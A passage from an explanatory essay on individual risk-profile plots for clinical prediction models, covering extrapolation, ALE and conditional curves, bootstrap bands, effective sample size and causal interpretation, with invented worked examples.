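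They also drew profiles in a larger simulation, with ten inputs and 2,000 cases, where only the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The networks' profiles for the first input differed considerably from the true line. Each plotted curve was an average over 50 separate fits, so a single network's curve can be further off.

The linear regression stayed accurate because its profile for x₁ has the same slope everywhere. The slope estimated along the diagonal was also right in the empty corner because the true relationship was linear. Correlation makes the slope harder to estimate, because one input rarely changes without the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is about 2.3 times as large as with unrelated inputs. That hardly mattered with 2,000 cases and little noise, but it could matter a great deal in a study with 100 events.

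A newer simulation study puts numbers on the difference between model types. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, used two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and a true formula that included their product. They fitted a spline model and boosted trees 30 times each, on 1,250 cases at a time. Then they measured the squared distance between the estimated and true curves for the first input. The last column is for accumulated local effects, an alternative average curve that avoids empty regions:

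| Model, after tuning | Error of partial dependence | Error of accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|
| Splines | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Boosted trees | 0.281 | 0.016 |

More data did not solve the problem for the boosted trees. With 10,000 cases and curves computed on held-out data, the error of the partial dependence plot was still 0.18. Nearly all of it was bias, meaning that the 30 fits were wrong in the same direction. The splines had a low error only because Heiß and colleagues had tuned them. When the spline model was allowed to overfit the same 10,000 cases, its error rose from 0.002 to 0.22, and almost all of that was variation between fits, as with the neural networks.

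These errors are for average curves. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the individual profiles that were averaged must have been at least as inaccurate overall.

### Accumulated local effects

The best-known way to avoid the empty regions comes from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. An accumulated local effects plot, or ALE plot, changes each patient's value only slightly:

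1. Divide the range of the input into intervals, usually with equal numbers of patients in each.
2. For each interval, take only the patients whose own value is inside it.
3. For each of these patients, predict the risk with the input at the upper edge of the interval and again at the lower edge, and subtract the second from the first.
4. Average these differences within the interval.
5. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

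A 97 kg person's weight might be changed to 95 and 100 kg, but never to 60 kg, so the altered records stay close to real ones.

The subtraction in the third step is needed to separate the effect of weight from that of waist. It works because each person's waist is the same in both predictions. A simpler plot would compare the average prediction for everyone who weighs about 97 kg with the average for people who weigh 62 kg. It would also avoid empty regions, but it would mix the two effects, because the heavier group has larger waists.

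Apley tested ALE plots on 200 cases with two closely related inputs, where the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree's partial dependence plot for x₁ was much too high at small values because the tree had overestimated the outcome in a region with no cases. The ALE plot was close to the true line. Apley also refitted neural networks 50 times. The ALE plots were accurate every time, but many of the partial dependence plots were useless.

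*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends ALE plots for correlated inputs and reserves partial dependence and ICE plots for independent ones. This advice is well supported for average curves, but it doesn't work for one patient, because an ALE plot is the same for everybody. In the invented population, people who weigh between 95 and 100 kg have an average waist of about 107 cm. That part of the curve describes the model's predictions for them and contains no information about a patient with an 82 cm waist.

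The ALE curve fits every patient only if the model has no interactions involving the input. The ALE curve and the patient's own profile then have the same shape on the scale where the model adds up its terms, even in the range that no data support, so the ALE plot adds nothing to the profile. If there are interactions, the ALE curve can be badly wrong for an individual. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, where X₂ raises the outcome for half the cases and lowers it for the rest, the ALE curve for X₂ would be flat, just like the partial dependence plot.

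You also can't apply the recipe to a single patient. That patient's value is in only one interval, so the result would be one difference, in effect the slope of the profile next to the dot. Apley doesn't offer the method as a substitute for individual curves, and points out that ICE plots have more in common with plots of interactions than with a single aggregate curve.

ALE plots also need a fair number of patients per interval. Heiß and colleagues found them more sensitive to small samples than partial dependence plots. Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods that can still extrapolate. Extrapolation seems most likely where patients are sparse and the intervals therefore wide, because moving a patient from one edge of an interval to the other is then no longer a small change.

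### Letting the other inputs move

Conditional methods keep the combinations realistic by preserving the relations between inputs. One version plots a curve of the model's average prediction at each weight on the grid, using only people who have that weight. Waist and other inputs related to weight therefore change along the curve instead of staying fixed.

The conditional curve uses different records from the plain profile, and it can also give a different answer. Suppose a model ignores weight and uses only waist, with log-odds of −8 + 0.06 × waist in centimetres. The plain profile for weight is flat for every patient, at 4.4% for someone with an 82 cm waist. The conditional curve rises from about 5% at 65 kg to about 15% at 95 kg, because the average waist rises from 83 to 105 cm between those weights. This curve is useful for finding out what the model typically predicts for people who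 weigh 95 kg, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model uses weight.

*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) reports that the conditional approach can also make inputs without any influence appear influential in models of survival over time. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, give a small example with a model containing the terms X₃ + 2X₄, where X₃ is either −1 or 1 and X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1. In the plain version, setting X₄ to 1 contributes 2. The conditional version adds the average X₃ among cases with that X₄, which is 0.76, so the contribution rises to about 2.76.

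They prove that, when two explanations treat interactions in the same way, the plain and conditional versions disagree only because of dependence between inputs. Their method therefore divides the data into regions where the dependence is weak and the two versions nearly agree. In the example, looking only at cases with X₃ = 1 is enough. For weight and waist, a region would have to be a narrow range of waist sizes, and the curve for a patient in that region would cover only the weights found there.

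Another version of the conditional approach leaves the patient's other inputs alone and limits the values that the varied input may take. Borgonovo and colleagues predict the input from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors among patients, and add them back to the predictions. In their test with two inputs at a correlation of 0.95, this still produced some records outside the range of the data, but not when they first converted the inputs to a normal distribution. The procedure scores how important an input is across the data set and doesn't produce a curve for one patient. Applied to a profile, the same idea would mean drawing only the part of the curve within the allowed values.

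SHAP requires the same choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the widely used TreeSHAP software by default replace inputs without regard to how they are related, so they evaluate the model on unrealistic records. The paper treats this as a drawback when the goal is to learn which inputs carry information in the population that produced the data. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, also uses unrestricted replacement by default, examines conditional replacement separately, and argues that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data.

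### In defence of the plain profile

A ceteris-paribus profile correctly shows what the model predicts at every value of the input, even for a combination that may never occur, such as a weight of 95 kg and a waist of 82 cm. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish between studying a fitted model because it will make future predictions and studying it to learn about the process behind the data. For the first purpose, a strange curve is informative because it shows what the model would predict for such a patient.

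Models do receive records with unusual combinations of values. A clinic may enter today's weight next to a waist measurement from two years ago, or somebody may type 95 instead of 59. Some patients are also unusual, such as a very muscular man with a narrow waist, for whom even the prediction at his actual values may be an extrapolation. The plain profile shows what the model predicts in these cases, while an ALE plot or a conditional curve would leave them out.

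A ceteris-paribus profile can also reveal a weakness in the model that the alternatives hide. Hooker and Mentch's forests responded to an input that had no effect on the outcome, and the rising profile correctly described that response. A developer who saw it could consider removing the input and refitting the model. A conditional curve would have risen whether or not the forests used that input.

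Avoiding every unseen combination would also rule out nearly all profiles. The heart-disease data that Wright and colleagues used have 13 inputs and 270 patients. Splitting each input in two gives 8,192 combinations, so at least 96% of them contain no patients. Profiles are usually less of a worry when the input being varied is almost unrelated to the others, because the data then contain many patients with each value and a wide mix of the other inputs.

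The defence has a limit, though, because two models can make nearly the same predictions for every patient in the data and still give very different profiles where there are no patients. This happens if one model predicts x₁, the other predicts x₂, and the two inputs are nearly equal in all the data. No test of accuracy on similar patients could show which model is right in the empty region. Hooker and Mentch's objection is therefore strongest against someone who reads that stretch of the curve as a fact about patients. It is weaker against a developer who reads it as a fact about one fitted model, though refitting the model could change the curve there.

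## How can a reader tell which part of the curve to trust?

Someone who sees only the finished plot usually has neither the development data nor the model, so whoever draws the plot has to add the warnings. The warnings below are for readers who want to treat the curve as evidence about patients. A developer who only wants to audit the model can do without them. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on explaining models often confuses auditing a model with learning about the world.

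### Marks along the axis

The simplest aid is the dot at the patient's actual value. Near the dot, the altered record differs little from the patient's real one, while at the far end of the curve it may differ by thirty years of age. But the dot doesn't show whether the training data included similar patients. Few patients are close to 97, for example, so the prediction at a 97-year-old's dot may be as poorly supported as the rest of the curve.

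A rug is a row of short ticks on the horizontal axis, one for each patient in the development data. It shows where the data thin out and where they end. When values are rounded, ticks can overlap, so 200 patients aged 70 look the same as one patient aged 101. A histogram under the plot solves this. In a house-price example, Goldstein and colleagues drew ticks only at the deciles of the input, which split the cases into ten equal groups. A wide gap between ticks near the end of the axis means that a tenth of the cases are spread over a long part of the curve.

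A histogram is more useful if its bars also separate patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. If a dataset has forty patients over 90 and only two of them died, the height of the curve there depends on those two deaths, even though forty patients may seem like enough.

Cutting the grid at chosen percentiles removes the ends of the curve instead of marking them. The effect of the usual cut, at the 5th and 95th percentiles, depends on the size of the study, because a percentile is a share of the patients, while support depends on their number. In a study of 100 patients, only five are above the 95th percentile, and the curve just below it may depend on only a few more. In a study of 23,000, about 1,150 are above it, so the cut can hide a part of the curve that the data support well. Cutting where fewer than a set number of patients remain, such as 50, avoids this problem. Neither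 kind of cut reveals gaps in the middle of the range or shows what the model predicts for patients beyond the cut, who will still get predictions from it.

### Counting similar patients

Each of these marks covers only one input, so they miss unusual combinations. To check the whole record, the analyst can define what counts as a similar patient, then count the development patients who are similar to the altered record at each grid value. For Patient A, similar patients could be those with signs of heart failure, a systolic pressure within 10 mmHg of hers, and an age within three years of the grid value. If the developers of her invented model had 20,000 patients, the count might be 240 at age 60, 22 at age 90, three at 95 and zero at 100.

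Readers can understand these numbers without knowing statistics. The analyst can also list the closest few patients at a grid value, with their outcomes, so that a doctor can judge whether they are comparable.

Counting similar patients stops working when the model has many inputs. If each condition keeps 30% of the patients and the inputs are unrelated, three conditions leave about 620 patients out of 23,000, and fifteen leave none. The analyst then has to drop some inputs or loosen the conditions, and the count depends heavily on those choices. In a random forest, counting the patients who share a final group with the altered record doesn't help, because every final group contains at least one patient, however different from the one being profiled.

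*Evaluation and explanation* (Zwanenburg, 2026) describes an automatic alternative in the R package `familiar`, which uses an isolation forest to give the points in an ICE plot a novelty score. The trees in an isolation forest split the data at random until each record is alone. Unusual records tend to need fewer splits, so the number of splits indicates how unusual a record is.

The score runs from 0 to 1 but has no fixed threshold. Zwanenburg's example is a random forest trained on 99 patients to predict ischaemic stroke. The scores in this example range from 0.40 to 0.50, and Zwanenburg concludes that none of the points is outside the distribution of the data. But ordinary records can score differently in another data set, so a reader would need to compare the scores with those of real patients.

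### Solid and dashed lines

A dashed line can mark the part of the curve that a reader should trust less. In their simulations, Hooker and Mentch drew individual curves as solid lines only where the value of x₁ was plausible given the other inputs, and as dashed lines elsewhere.

Hooker and Mentch generated their own data, so they knew how the inputs were related and could mark two standard deviations around the expected value. With real patients, the analyst has to estimate this range. A simple way is to predict the varied input from all the others with a regression, then draw the curve as a solid line within two residual standard deviations of the prediction and as a dashed line elsewhere. In the invented population of weights and waists, the curve for someone with an 82 cm waist would be solid from 53 to 80 kg.

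This method catches implausible combinations for each patient, but a plausible value can still be rare. For someone with a 130 cm waist, the line would be solid from 107 to 134 kg, although only about one person in 740 has a waist that large. The regression may also misestimate how the inputs are related, especially for unusual patients. It is therefore safer to also require a minimum number of similar patients before drawing a solid line.

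Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts of many patients' curves could be strongly misleading. The average would include different patients at different body weights, so the effect of waist size could appear to be an effect of weight.

### Bootstrap bands

A bootstrap band shows how much the curve might have changed if the developers had happened to study different patients. To make one for a single patient's profile, the analyst follows these steps:

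1. Draw patients at random from the development data, with replacement, until the new data set is as large as the original.
2. Repeat the whole model-building process on the new data, including any selection of inputs.
3. Compute the patient's profile with the new model, on the same grid as before.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few hundred times. Zwanenburg's rule of thumb for a 95% interval is at least 400 models.
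5. At each grid value, shade the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the predictions.

This version is called the non-parametric bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap keeps every patient's inputs and simulates new outcomes from the fitted model, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% dies in about a tenth of the simulated data sets. The other steps are the same.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* how much the uncertainty of a prediction depends on the size of the development data. They built two logistic regressions to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients with 2,851 deaths and the other from a random 500 of them with 35 deaths. They then made 10,000 bootstrap models for each and compared the predictions for the same five people. The intervals were far wider for the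 model built from 500 patients, which gave one person a predicted risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%. If a profile had a band that wide, most of its shape could be due to chance.

The band covers each grid value separately, so it doesn't show whether the refitted curves inside it are smooth or stepped, or whether they cross. Drawing 50 of the curves as thin lines makes this easier to see. The band also doesn't show how certain the change in predicted risk between two ages is, because a refitted model that is too high at one age is often too high at the other. The analyst can get an interval for the change by subtracting the two predictions within each refitted model and taking percentiles of the differences.

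A band can even disappear where the data are thinnest. If there were only five patients over 100 and all survived, a decision tree that puts them in their own final group predicts a risk of 0%. Nearly every resample contains at least one of the five, so refitted trees with the same split also predict 0%, and the band at age 102 could have no width. The parametric bootstrap doesn't help, because it simulates these patients' outcomes from a predicted risk of 0%.

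### Effective sample size

Few readers know whether a standard deviation of ten percentage points is a lot for a predicted risk. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, translate it into a number of patients. Imagine N patients with exactly the same inputs, whose risk is p. Each outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p × (1 − p). The proportion of the N patients who have the outcome has a variance of p × (1 − p) / N. The effective sample size is the N at which this proportion would be as uncertain as the model's prediction:

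p × (1 − p) / N = variance of the prediction

N = p × (1 − p) / variance of the prediction

In practice, p is the model's predicted risk, and the variance can be calculated from the refitted models' predictions. Patient A has a predicted risk of 5.2% at age 60. If the standard deviation there is 0.5 percentage points, N is 0.052 × 0.948 / 0.005², or about 2,000. At age 95, her predicted risk is 47.5%. If the standard deviation there is 10 percentage points, N is 0.475 × 0.525 / 0.10², or about 25. The table adds four more ages and the number of similar patients. All the standard deviations and patient counts are invented.

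| Age | Predicted risk | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Effective sample size | Similar patients in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2% | 0.5 | about 2,000 | 240 |
| 70 | 10.9% | 1 | about 970 | 310 |
| 80 | 21.4% | 2 | about 420 | 190 |
| 90 | 37.8% | 6 | about 65 | 22 |
| 95 | 47.5% | 10 | about 25 | 3 |
| 100 | 57.4% | 14 | about 12 | 0 |

The effective sample size is larger than the number of similar patients at every age, because the model also learns from people who differ from Patient A. At 60, for example, patients without heart failure help determine the effect of age. At 100, the data contain nobody like her, so the effective sample size of 12 comes entirely from other kinds of patients, on the assumption that the same formula applies to her.

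The number can also rise again under extreme extrapolation. In a logistic regression, the standard deviation of the predicted risk is roughly p × (1 − p) times the standard deviation of the log-odds, so

N ≈ 1 / (p × (1 − p) × variance of the log-odds).

As the risk approaches 0 or 1, p × (1 − p) approaches zero, which increases N. If someone entered an age of 200 for Patient A, the model would predict a risk of 99.98%. The effective sample size would be about 250, ten times as large as at age 95, even if the standard deviation of the log-odds were also ten times as large, at 4. Thomassen and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive, but it follows from their assumption that the model is correct. If risk really kept rising with age, it would eventually be close to 100%.

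### Five models for the same heart attack patients

The 2023 formulas covered only linear regression, logistic regression and related models. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to any model that predicts the risk of a yes-or-no outcome, using the bootstrap to estimate the variance. The team used data from the same heart attack trial as Riley and colleagues. They fitted five types of model, with 15 candidate inputs, to the 23,034 patients treated in the United States and tested the models on the 17,796 treated elsewhere.

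By the usual measures, the models were almost equally good. The c-statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. It was 0.83 for the logistic regression and 0.82 for the other four. All five slightly underestimated the average risk. For individual patients, however, the predicted risks differed substantially between models, and the effective sample sizes differed even more:

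| Model | Lowest effective sample size | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks its coefficients) | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, an effective sample size of 2,532 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and an effective sample size of 4 corresponds to about 13 points. The highest effective sample size for the logistic regression is nearly three times the number of patients in the data. Effective sample sizes exceeded the number of patients only for patients whose predicted risk, p, was extremely low, where p × (1 − p) is close to zero.

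Thomassen and colleagues also tested whether the bootstrap gives the right answer. They simulated outcomes from fitted models, so they could work out the true effective sample size for each patient. For logistic regression, they ran 1,000 simulations with 500 resamples each, and the non-parametric bootstrap agreed closely with both the formula and the true values. They then compared all five models in 100 smaller simulations, based on 2,812 of the patients, with 200 bootstrap models each:

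| Model | Effective sample size from the non-parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | accurate |
| Elastic net | close to the true values on average |
| XGBoost | somewhat too high |
| Random forest | much too high |
| Neural network | too low |

The results on the real patients use the parametric bootstrap because it was more accurate overall. Overestimating the effective sample size means underestimating the variance. An ordinary bootstrap band is therefore likely to be too narrow around a random forest's profile and too wide around a neural network's.

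These results come from one data set, and the simulations kept the models' tuning settings fixed, so they leave out one source of variation. The random forest also ran on default settings, so a median of 4 may not be typical of carefully tuned forests. Even so, someone who saw only the c-statistics would have seen little difference between the five models.

A hospital rarely has the data used to develop the model it uses, so it usually can't run the bootstrap itself. Thomassen and colleagues propose that developers save the models refitted in the bootstrap and distribute them with the main one. A user could then run a patient's altered records through all of them and draw a band around the profile.

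### Should patients see the uncertainty?

Riley and colleagues recommend that developers report the uncertainty of individual predictions, which most calculators leave out. CRASH, a calculator for patients with head injuries, reports it as an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it predicts a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for these patients, doesn't give an interval.

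The patient groups that Riley and colleagues consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a type of cancer, remembered a consultant quoting a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This member thought it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some would not want to know. People who join such groups may be unusually interested in research, so their views are a limited guide to what most patients want.

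One argument against showing an interval is that a risk already expresses uncertainty. If a doctor says that 30 out of 100 similar people will die within five years, the patient still doesn't know whether they will be one of the 30. Adding uncertainty about the 30 itself may only confuse them. Some also worry that an interval could make patients anxious and reduce their trust in doctors. Riley and colleagues take these objections seriously and don't recommend showing intervals to patients by default. The objections seem weaker for a profile that only doctors and developers will see.

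Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% predicted risk of prostate cancer, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy anyway, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more information first. A horizontal line at the decision threshold makes this easier to judge on a profile. If the whole band is on one side of the line, developing the model on a different sample of patients would be unlikely to change the decision, even if the band is wide.

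Accounting for uncertainty can also change the prediction itself. In another of their examples, a man has decided to have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%. A profile that averages the bootstrap models' curves could therefore cross a threshold at a slightly different age than the original model's profile.

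### Narrow bands around wrong curves

The refitted models used to draw a band usually belong to the same family, so they share that family's errors. Suppose the log-odds of death in patients like Patient A really rise by 0.08 a year until age 85 and then stay level. Her true risk at 95 would be the same as at 85, or 28.9%, but her model predicts 47.5%. If nearly all the development patients are between 55 and 80, every resample contains the same rising trend, and every refitted model continues it in a straight line. With enough patients, the band at 95 might run from 46% to 49%. Adding more patients of the same ages would narrow the band further but would not move it closer to 28.9%.

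A tree that levels off after its last cut-off can give the same false reassurance, as can an analyst's cap on age before fitting. Away from the data, a band would be a better warning for Hooker and Mentch's neural networks, which varied a lot between fits, than for their random forests, whose errors were mainly in a consistent direction.

Effective sample size has the same weakness, because its calculation assumes that the model is correct. Thomassen and colleagues' 2023 paper includes an example with 1,214 heart attack patients, of whom only 28 were in shock when they arrived at hospital. In a logistic regression with age and shock as inputs, the effective sample size for these 28 ranged from 22 to 56. It was far higher in a model with age alone, which gives them the same predicted risk as other patients of their age. But shock strongly predicts death, so the age-only model is probably further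 from the truth for these patients, even though its predictions appear more certain. Thomassen and colleagues doubt that effective sample sizes can be compared between models at all. The logistic regression's high median is therefore not a reason to trust its profile over the random forest's.

The ovarian cancer study, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much ordinary refitting leaves out. The table shows the average width of the range that contains the middle 95% of predictions for one patient:

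| Patients per training sample | Same model refitted | Model, data definitions and hospital also varied |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 39 |

With 10,000 patients, a conventional band would thus cover about a tenth of the full range. At a 10% risk threshold, on average 1% of the refitted models would have led to a different decision from the majority for a given patient, compared with 11% when everything varied. The outcome was common (37% of the tumours were malignant), and the ranges would usually be smaller for a rarer one. These predictions were for real patients, and the models' predictions could differ even more for the altered records at the ends of a profile.

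As a starting point, the researchers suggest giving no prediction when the effective sample size is below 10. Patient A's prediction at age 100 has an effective sample size of 12, so it would pass this test, although the data contain nobody like her.

Checking a model against data from new patients can reveal errors that refitting can't. Riley and colleagues show such a check for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%, so the prediction was probably too low. However, this check groups people by predicted risk. Patient A's record with age set to 95 would be grouped with everyone else whose predicted risk is about 47.5%, and most of them might be younger people with more severe heart attacks. The predictions could match the outcomes for the group as a whole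 even if the model were badly wrong about 95-year-olds.

### Comparing equally accurate models

A more direct test for shared errors is to fit several kinds of model to the same data, keep those that predict held-out patients about equally well, and plot the patient's profile from each in one figure. Where the curves separate, their shape depends more on the type of model than on the data. This happens at 95 for Patient A, where the logistic regression and decision tree curves separate.

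The models being compared need to extrapolate in different ways. A random forest and boosted trees both level off beyond their last cut-offs, so their agreement at 95 is no evidence that the actual risk levels off. A spline regression, boosted trees and a neural network would make a better comparison.

As with the edited pneumonia model, you usually can't tell from overall accuracy which curve is right at the ends. If the curves disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models fitted to the same records share any bias in them and may all be wrong in the same way.

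### Calculators that refuse some values

Some risk calculators, such as PREVENT, give no estimate if a required input is missing or outside a stated range. PREVENT predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over 10 and 30 years. According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Online Calculator*, its equations come from data on over 6.5 million US adults. The association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide*, dated April 2026, gives the validated age range as 30 to 79, for people without established cardiovascular disease. Its *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* also lists a body mass index above 39.9 as outside the validated range. Users can replace an out-of-range value with the closest permitted one, but the result may be too high or too low.

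An age profile drawn with this calculator would stop at 79, but one drawn with other software may continue. Elation Health's medical record system, which offers the same equations, flags an out-of-range value, calculates with the nearest permitted value and labels the result "directional". A profile drawn that way would be flat above the limit, like one from a model with a cap on age. In one example on the company's help page, the patient has a body mass index of 41, and the screen shows dashes in place of the heart failure estimates but still shows a risk level for disease of the arteries.

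Fixed limits are easy to understand and prevent the most extreme extrapolation. But each limit applies to one input, so a patient's values can all be within the limits and still rarely occur together. That should matter less with data from 6.5 million people than with data from a few hundred. The limits also can't cover information that isn't entered into the calculator. For example, the American Heart Association advises against using PREVENT for people with a coronary calcium score of 300 or more, but the calculator has no field for that score, so the user has to know the rule.

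### Drawing a profile that shows its own limits

The aids work best together, because each leaves out something that another can show. The following procedure is practical for a reader with both the model and its development data. Its numbers are conventions, and a different study may need different ones.

1. Choose the range before looking at the curve. Stay within any limits that the developers have stated, and stop at the lowest and highest values in the development data.
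2. Plot the predicted risk with a dot at the patient's own value. If there is a decision threshold, add it as a horizontal line.
3. Put a histogram of the input under the curve, with patients who had the outcome in a darker shade.
4. Count the similar patients at each grid value, using the few inputs that matter most to the model. Draw the line solid where there are at least 20 and the value is plausible given the other inputs, and dashed elsewhere.
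5. Add a bootstrap band that repeats the whole model-building process. For forests, boosted trees and neural networks, use the parametric version.
6. Print the effective sample size at a few grid values, next to the number of similar patients.
7. Add thin lines for one or two equally accurate models that extrapolate differently.
8. In the caption, name the model and its version, and state any caps or constraints on the input, the rule for the dashed line and the definition of a similar patient.

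With the invented counts, Patient A's curve would be solid at age 90, where there are 22 similar patients, and dashed at 95, where there are three. If the oldest patient in the data were 98, the curve would end there. At 95, the band would run from roughly 28% to 67%, and a thin line from the decision tree would pass below it at 25%.

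## Does the curve say what changing the value would do to the patient?

A profile can be based on thousands of similar patients, have a narrow band and agree across several models, and still be wrong about the effect of treatment. Those checks concern how well the model predicts risk for people who already have a given value. A doctor considering a drug wants to know what would happen to a patient if the drug changed that value.

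### One blood pressure, two prognoses

Patient A's predicted risk is 5.2% at her own systolic pressure of 100 and 7.6% at 80. Suppose the development data contain 1,000 patients like her at each of three pressures. Suppose also that their survival depends only on whether they are in shock or close to it, a state in which the heart pumps too little blood for the organs. In this state 30% die, and otherwise 2%, whatever the pressure:

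| Systolic pressure | Patients in or near shock | Deaths among them | Deaths among the others | Risk in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 60 | 16 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 114 | 34 | 18 | 5.2% |
| 120 | 57 | 17 | 19 | 3.6% |

The last column matches Patient A's blood-pressure profile, so the model predicts correctly for each group. But in this invented example, pressure itself has no effect on anyone's survival. If a patient who isn't in shock takes a drug that lowers her pressure from 100 to 80, her risk stays at 2%, but the model's prediction rises to 7.6%. If doctors give a patient in shock a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and her pressure rises from 80 to 100, the prediction drops to 5.2% while her risk stays at 30%.

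In real patients, very low blood pressure is itself harmful because it deprives the organs of blood, so raising it may help. The slope of the profile combines that harm with the danger of whatever made the pressure low, and the model has no input that could separate them.

Statisticians call this confounding. Shock causes both low pressure and death, so the two are correlated even where neither affects the other. If the model had an input for shock, the pressure profile in this example would be flat, at 2% for patients without shock and 30% for patients with it.

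High readings can mislead in the same way. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes an older patient who has just had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. High blood pressure without symptoms is an expected response in the first 24 to 48 hours, and repeated alerts about it could lead staff to lower it too fast and harm the patient. A profile that shows predicted risk rising at high pressures could encourage the same mistake.

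### Asthma and intensive care

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a well-known example of treatment having a hidden effect on predicted risk. In 2015, Rich Caruana and co-workers built several models to predict death from pneumonia, and one of them predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. This was because hospital policy sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment than other patients.

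As an invented example, suppose that 18% of asthma patients would die on an ordinary ward but 6% die in intensive care, and that 11% of other patients die on the ward. Changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk from 11% to 6%. Both predictions are right as long as asthma patients keep going to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to choose whom to treat less intensively would start with the asthma patients, removing the care that had kept their risk at 6% rather than 18%.

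Adding intensive care as an input might not solve the problem. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the data contain no asthma patients on ordinary wards, so a prediction for such a patient would be an extrapolation.

Intensive treatment probably also explains the falling risks that Lengerich and colleagues found at very high creatinine and sodium. Ordinary medication has a similar effect. A patient with a blood pressure of 130 may never have had high blood pressure, or may be taking tablets that brought it down from 170. A model without an input for medication treats the two readings alike.

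Padmanabhan and colleagues cite the asthma case as a reason to use explanation methods. The case does support using them, because a doctor who saw the predicted risk drop after entering "asthma" would immediately suspect a problem. But few people have such firm expectations about inputs such as monocytes or globulin, so an equally misleading slope for one of those could be mistaken for a discovery.

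### Inputs on the causal path

Confounding comes from causes that the model leaves out. A different problem arises when the model includes an input that the varied one affects.

Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from weight and systolic pressure, among other inputs. It adds 0.02 to the log-odds per kilogram and 0.03 per unit of pressure, and both numbers are the true causal effects. A woman weighs 90 kg and has a pressure of 150 and a predicted risk of 10%. Losing 10 kg would lower her pressure by 8. Her weight profile keeps the pressure at 150 and gives a risk of 8.3% at 80 kg. If both her weight and her pressure are updated, the model predicts 6.7%. The profile leaves out almost half of the benefit because losing weight also reduces her risk by lowering her blood pressure.

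An input's effect through other inputs can even be opposite to its direct effect. Zhao and Hastie show this with house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices generally rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but a random forest's individual curves show predicted prices falling with distance, mainly very close to the centres. They suggest that location affects things such as crime, which lower prices in the city. The curves hold these fixed, leaving the value of living near work. The rising trend is relevant to someone who wonders why suburban houses cost more, while the falling curves are relevant to someone comparing two otherwise identical areas.

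Some inputs are effects of the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a grade by a few points won't change how long the student worked. Models that diagnose an existing disease often use inputs of this kind. The cell features in Lu and colleagues' breast-mass data are consequences of the tumour, so a rising profile for cell shape helps to recognise cancer but doesn't show how to prevent or treat it.

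### When a profile can be read causally

Zhao and Hastie start from a coincidence. The formula for a partial dependence plot is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment, known as the back-door adjustment:

average outcome if input j were set to z for everyone = average, over all patients, of E(outcome given input j = z and the patient's other inputs)

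E stands for the expected value. A partial dependence plot calculates the right-hand side, with the model's prediction in place of E. The two sides are equal if the other inputs meet two conditions, together called the back-door criterion:

1. None of them is an effect of the varied input.
2. Together they block every back-door path between the varied input and the outcome.

A back-door path is a chain of causal links that starts with an arrow into the varied input, such as pressure ← shock → death. Holding shock fixed blocks this path. If shock isn't among the inputs, the path stays open and the curve mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of shock.

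The model's predictions must also be close to the true risks, and the data must include patients who share Patient A's other inputs at each value of the varied input. If all of this holds, the argument for the average curve also applies to a single profile. Among people who share Patient A's other inputs, those with a value of z are then comparable to the rest, so the height of her curve at z is the proportion of such people who would have the outcome if someone set the input to z. We can't tell from this proportion whether Patient A herself would have the outcome.

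None of the three inputs in Patient A's model meets both conditions. Age fails the first because heart failure is partly an effect of age, and the age profile holds heart failure fixed. Heart failure also fails the first, because a weak heart can lower blood pressure. Blood pressure fails the second because the model doesn't include shock.

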